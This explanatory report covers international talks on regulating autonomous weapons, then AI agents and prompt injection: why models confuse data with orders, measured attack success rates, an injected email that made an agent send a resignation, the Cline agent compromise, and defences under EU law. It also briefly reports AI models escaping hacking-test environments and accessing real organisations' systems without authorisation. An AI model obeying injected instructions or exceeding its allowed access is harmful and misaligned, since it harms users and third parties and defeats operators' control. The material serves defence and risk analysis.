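### What the Red Cross wanted to add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had urged states to keep the July draft intact and begin negotiating a treaty based on it. It also proposed two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August.

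The first was to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon launched on the earlier information could destroy the bus when it is full of civilians, even if the weapon's sensors recognised the vehicle correctly.

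This rule would prevent many failures caused by out-of-date data, but it would not stop a weapon from mistaking one kind of object for another. The loitering weapon could still attack army lorries, which are military by nature, and would still misidentify 2% of civilian lorries. It could no longer target civilian lorries that the enemy had borrowed to carry ammunition, which an army might consider a serious loss.

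The second addition was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. A person's legal protection can change within seconds, and the sign may be as slight as a dropped rifle. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Some weapons may do so in some settings, but this general claim is not evidence that a particular weapon recognises surrender.

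### A commander who knows of a fault

The measures are addressed to states, so they would reach a commander mainly through training, orders and the design of the weapon. Suppose the commander of the loitering weapons learns that mud on the lorries causes the software to make errors.

If tests have measured how much mud raises the error rate, the commander can anticipate the effects and limit them by waiting for dry weather or choosing a road with less civilian traffic. But Article 57 still requires every feasible precaution, so knowing the size of the increase does not make the attack lawful.

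If nobody has measured the effect of mud, a rule against using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit would prohibit launches on muddy roads until someone had tested the weapon there. Boulanin and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from existing law, so the rule would make the commander's duty clearer but hardly stricter.

The same is true of most of the measures in the drafts.

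| Subject | Basis in existing law | What the drafts added |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating and limiting effects | Ban on indiscriminate attacks; precautions under Article 57 | An explicit application to autonomous weapons |
| Limits on targets, time and area | Article 57, where such limits are feasible | A list of the limits to consider |
| Testing | Implied by Article 36 weapon reviews | Tests and simulations as a named method |
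| Training | General duty to instruct troops in the law | Instruction in what the weapon does badly |
| Bias in data and automation bias | No specific rule | A recommendation to reduce both |
| Investigation | Duty to investigate possible war crimes | Internal mechanisms for incidents with these weapons |

Turkey agreed to join the consensus only on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. It added that "must" applies to each state only as far as that state is already bound, and that accepting the wording does not make it customary law. Turkey, like the United States, has not joined Additional Protocol I, so a paragraph that repeats the Protocol may add nothing to either country's obligations.

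The report could still affect which failures count as foreseeable. Governments that have debated data bias and automation bias for three years will find it hard to claim that such failures surprised them. But this applies only to general kinds of failure, because a warning about bias gives a commander no figures for a particular weapon.

### The Pentagon's own directive

The United States has its own policy on these weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target.

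In some ways, the directive is more specific about known failures than the Geneva drafts are. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat them, which should include attempts to feed them false data. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask for further human input. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Such a check, run for long enough, might have caught the Patriot's mixed clock calculation.

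Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against very fast or massed attacks do not need this approval, although the testing rules still apply. The exemption makes sense for weapons that the armed forces have used for decades, but the operators of these weapons also have the least time to correct a mistake.

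The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which include traceability and reliability. This suggests that the United States accepts these ideas as internal policy but does not want other states to treat them as international law, which would explain its position in Geneva better than a belief that they are unworkable. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, quoted by Yu, sees the same preference for voluntary rules in American policy on cyber and space weapons.

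American commanders must follow the Pentagon's internal policy, whereas the Geneva report is not binding. But the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and by late September the Pentagon had not published one. Yu notes that the 2023 version contains provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva. If the update drops them too, American commanders will lose the more detailed of the two sets of rules.

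### The decision in November

The experts' report recommended that the treaty's members endorse its contents and decide by consensus how to continue the work. The members met in Geneva in November for a Review Conference, which is held every few years to assess the treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that total halfway through the conference.

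Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. On 20 November the members instead gave the expert group until 2028 to keep drafting an instrument. The group is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

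Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. The extra two years could still help if delegations use them to define predictability and reliability, which Russia said it was willing to do. Definitions would not overcome the United States' objection to new duties, and under the consensus rule either country could still block a binding text in 2028.

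States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s. Russia said that moving the issue to another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's limits and the deleted requirements, but it would bind only the states that joined, which would probably not include the United States or Russia.

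## AI agents and hidden instructions in the material they read

Data falsified by an enemy are the best-known danger for AI agents, though the United Nations drafts on autonomous weapons did not mention them separately. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses and carries out steps such as opening web pages, answering email, editing files, running commands or buying things. An outsider who puts instructions in a web page or an email can sometimes make the agent follow them as if its user had written them. Security specialists call this *prompt injection*.

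The operator is usually the company that gives an agent access to its accounts, and the user is the employee who gives the agent a task. The developer supplies the model and the software around it. Someone who connects an agent to their personal inbox is both operator and user.

### Why a model can mistake data for orders

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C explained why an AI agent may follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. The agent's software joins the user's request and the outside material into a single text, and the model then repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Nothing in this process marks one passage as a command and another as material to read. A recruiter's program that scores CVs may therefore approve an applicant whose CV contains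 a hidden instruction to do so.

Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which attackers type commands into ordinary fields on a web page. Engineers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as commands. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can train a model to put the user's instructions first, label outside text as data, or scan for suspicious passages. These measures make attacks harder, but a filter for known phrases misses new wordings. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

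Injected text can change an agent's goal, whereas the tape on the speed limit sign only made a car misread the limit it was meant to obey. The possible harm from injected text therefore depends on everything the agent has permission to do, even if its user gave it a small task.

### A known weakness with a measured rate

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and by the end of 2025 no operator could reasonably claim to be surprised by the problem. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a document could manipulate the browser, and the browser company Brave warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable, according to Fortune (2025). That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David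 C also thinks developers may never eliminate it.

Models have since become much more resistant to prompt injection. No attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on GPT-5.6 had worked more often through tools and outside content than when typed directly into a chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). This matters for agents because they spend much of their time reading outside content.

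The table gives success rates for attacks on four Claude models. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat, and the last two from Anthropic's September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
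| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's 2026 attacks | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10; 4.8% after 15 |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's 2026 attacks | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10; 1.0% after 15 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. They come from a test that Gray Swan, a security firm, ran with 1,804 attacks from public competitions. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. An operator's choice of model therefore makes a large difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

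A published rate depends on the set of attacks tested. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, but the September card gives 4.8% for the same model, most likely because the later figure includes 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios.

Anthropic also reports a stress test in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios it would later attack, with 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of attempts succeeded. An automatic scan of incoming material cut this to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the scan. Real attackers seldom know their target so well or get so many tries, and Anthropic considers the test far harsher than normal use.

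A test with an earlier version of the attacker showed that another safeguard, meant to prevent misuse by customers, had made the agent easier for outsiders to hijack. Fable 5.1 passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests in the test. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 almost 10% of the time, but none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

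### How small chances add up

If every attack had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attacks would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts an attack success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 34% and 63%, presumably because almost all attacks fail on some targets but succeed quickly on others. The formula therefore overstates the risk from repeated attacks on one target.

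An operator with many agents can calculate the expected number of successful attacks by multiplying the number of attacks by the average success rate, as in the expected-harm model. This holds whether or not the attacks are independent.

If a company's agents read a million outside documents a year and one in 1,000 contains an attack, the company should expect one successful attack a year at a success rate of 0.1%, and ten at 1%. These successes may also come all at once. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If every agent runs the same model, wording that works on one will probably work on many others, just as one software fault can affect a whole fleet of taxis at once.

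### Why approval often fails

OpenAI describes a test in which its automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. A user who was away would have found out only afterwards, and even one watching the screen would have had only moments to stop the message after the first odd sentence appeared.

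A confirmation request makes the agent wait, which gives a person time to intervene. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask before consequential steps such as purchases and emails, and advises users to check what information they are about to share. This works if requests are rare and clear. An employee who approves a hundred harmless steps a day has little reason to read the next one carefully, and automation bias makes a quick click more likely. A request can also omit important information, as when "Send the report?" doesn't show that the agent has changed the recipient.

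Developers are also replacing some of these approval requests with automatic checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now uses a second program by default to block potentially dangerous actions. This may be safer than relying on a person who approves everything, but an operator can no longer assume that an employee sees each step.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline, a company that makes a popular AI coding assistant, had weeks of warning about an agent it had deployed. In December 2025 it set up an agent based on Claude to sort the bug reports posted on its public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic's software for connecting Claude to GitHub normally accepts requests only from people with permission to change a project, but Cline switched that restriction off so that the agent would respond to anyone. Cline also let the agent run commands and did not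 fully separate it from the system that published new versions of the product.

On 1 January 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan privately warned Cline that text in a bug report could take over its agent and expose the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Khan got no useful reply and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day, but when it tried to cancel the exposed credentials, it left one working.

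On 17 February someone used that credential, probably obtained through the weakness Khan had reported, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It was downloaded about 4,000 times in about eight hours, and anyone who installed it also received OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. OpenClaw is not malicious, so the damage seems to have been slight, but the attacker could have added something far worse.

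Nobody was supervising the agent as it read each report, so its users had no realistic chance to step in. Cline could have acted much earlier. The NCSC had published its guidance about two weeks before Cline introduced the agent, and 39 days passed between Khan's warning and the agent's removal. Removing the agent's ability to run commands might have made the sorting less thorough, but protecting every customer's computer mattered much more.

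Cline is mainly responsible because it chose the permissions and missed the warning. Anthropic supplied a model that outsiders could mislead, but also a default setting that would have kept most of them out. Cline published an account of its mistakes and stopped relying on a long-lived credential in its release process. It faced few consequences beyond repairs and embarrassment.

Agents can also exceed their limits without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents in old transcripts, which it began reviewing after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform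 for sharing AI models. Operators therefore need limits that work whatever the reason for an agent's behaviour, and records that let them discover a breach.

### What an operator can settle beforehand

David C recommends designing the system on the assumption that an attacker may control the model. Ordinary software, which does not follow instructions in the text it processes, should restrict what the model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the NCSC advises that a language model may be the wrong tool.

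Suppose a company uses an agent to read suppliers' emails and pay 1,000 invoices a month. The simplest safeguard is to limit the agent's access. It needs the invoice inbox and the supplier list, but not the staff's personal mail or the power to change passwords. OpenAI similarly advises people to use its browser agent without logging in to websites unless the task requires it. Fortune (2025) also mentions a "Watch Mode", meant to keep users alert while the agent works on sensitive sites.

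The company can also separate reading from paying. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose material it is processing. A stranger who emails the company cannot make payments, so an agent that reads strangers' emails should not be able to either. The agent could instead fill in a form with a supplier number, an amount and a date. An ordinary program would check the form against the company's orders and pay only into accounts already on file. Injected text could still put a false amount on the form, but it could not send the money to a thief.

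This makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer act when a supplier writes that its bank has changed or asks to be paid in two parts. A person has to handle those cases, and the company has to decide how many there should be. If 60 of the 1,000 invoices are large or involve new account details, and each takes five minutes to check, the staff spend five hours a month on them. Checking all 1,000 would take 83 hours and remove most of the reason for having an agent. The staff would probably read 60 requests more carefully than 1,000.

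For payments to new accounts, a 24-hour delay gives people time to notice a mistake, provided that someone receives an alert and can cancel. The cost is that some suppliers wait a day longer. A spending cap limits the damage even if nobody notices at once:

greatest loss = daily cap × days until someone stops the agent

With a cap of €5,000 and a weekly review, the company could lose up to €35,000. A daily review would reduce this to €5,000 without changing the cap. The agent would have to leave invoices above the cap to the staff.

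In the expected-harm model, a better language model lowers the chance of failure, a delay raises the chance of rescue, and a cap lowers the harm. As models improve, some delays and caps may cost more than they save. An agent that encounters 100 attacks a year and follows 0.1% of them will fail about once in ten years. If each failure costs at most €1,000, the expected loss is €100 a year, which hardly justifies hours of checking. If the agent can empty an account of €1 million, the expected loss is €100,000 a year. Better models are therefore a reason to relax the checks on small, reversible actions long before those on large or irreversible ones.

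Monitoring helps because attackers usually need several tries. David C advises operators to record what the model reads and does, and to investigate failed attempts to use its tools, which may be the first sign of an attack. One drawback is the loss of privacy, since those records may contain all of the employees' correspondence.

### What Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some of these precautions, but only for certain uses. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act (2024) sets out the duties of *deployers*, the people and organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their professional activities. The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. Systems used to choose job applicants, judge creditworthiness, grade students or control critical infrastructure are generally high-risk. An agent that pays invoices, sorts bug reports or answers ordinary email usually is not, even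 if it could do a lot of damage. Article 26 would not have covered Cline's agent.

An agent that screens CVs would normally fall inside it.

| Duty under Article 26 | Meaning for a company that screens CVs |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Use the agent only with the safeguards and connections its maker specifies |
| Assign human oversight | Give trained recruiters the authority and support to overrule it |
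| Ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls them | Choose suitable application material; the company does not control what applicants write |
| Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use | Tell the maker and the authorities if it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and stop using it |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Preserve records that can show which applications affected the results |

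The rule on input data is a poor fit for prompt injection, because a CV may be relevant and representative and still contain hidden instructions. The Act places the main duty to make a system resistant to such manipulation on its provider, the Act's term for the developer. But a company that turns a general-purpose agent into a CV screener may itself become the provider and take on the heavier duties of that role.

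A deployer must suspend a system when it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions for use. Knowing that prompt injection exists can hardly be enough, or no company could use a language model to screen CVs. Finding that hidden text had raised several applicants' scores would be a much stronger reason, because other applicants would have lost a fair chance. The company could not then keep using the system while it waited for an update, as Waymo did when the Austin school district asked it to pause.

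Article 26 was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as CV screeners, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once it applies, a deployer that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Until then, companies still have to obey existing laws on discrimination, data protection and negligence.

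### The Product Liability Directive and the maker

A fine goes to the state and does not compensate anyone. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive deals with compensation but is aimed at manufacturers instead of operators. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence, or if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

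Two of the directive's rules suit prompt injection well. A maker's liability is not reduced when a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence is weak for a failure that specialists have described publicly since 2022. It is harder to say whether an agent that resists 99.9% of attacks is defective at all. The test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a developer will argue that nobody can expect perfection. According to the directive's preamble, however, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe.

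The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for business, and the loss of private data. If a hijacked agent deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim against the agent's maker. A company whose agent paid a thief would not have a claim, because the directive covers neither businesses nor purely financial losses.

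The directive does not apply to operators unless they substantially modify a product or otherwise take on a maker's role. Someone harmed by an operator's careless choice of permissions must usually rely on national negligence law and prove that the operator was at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.
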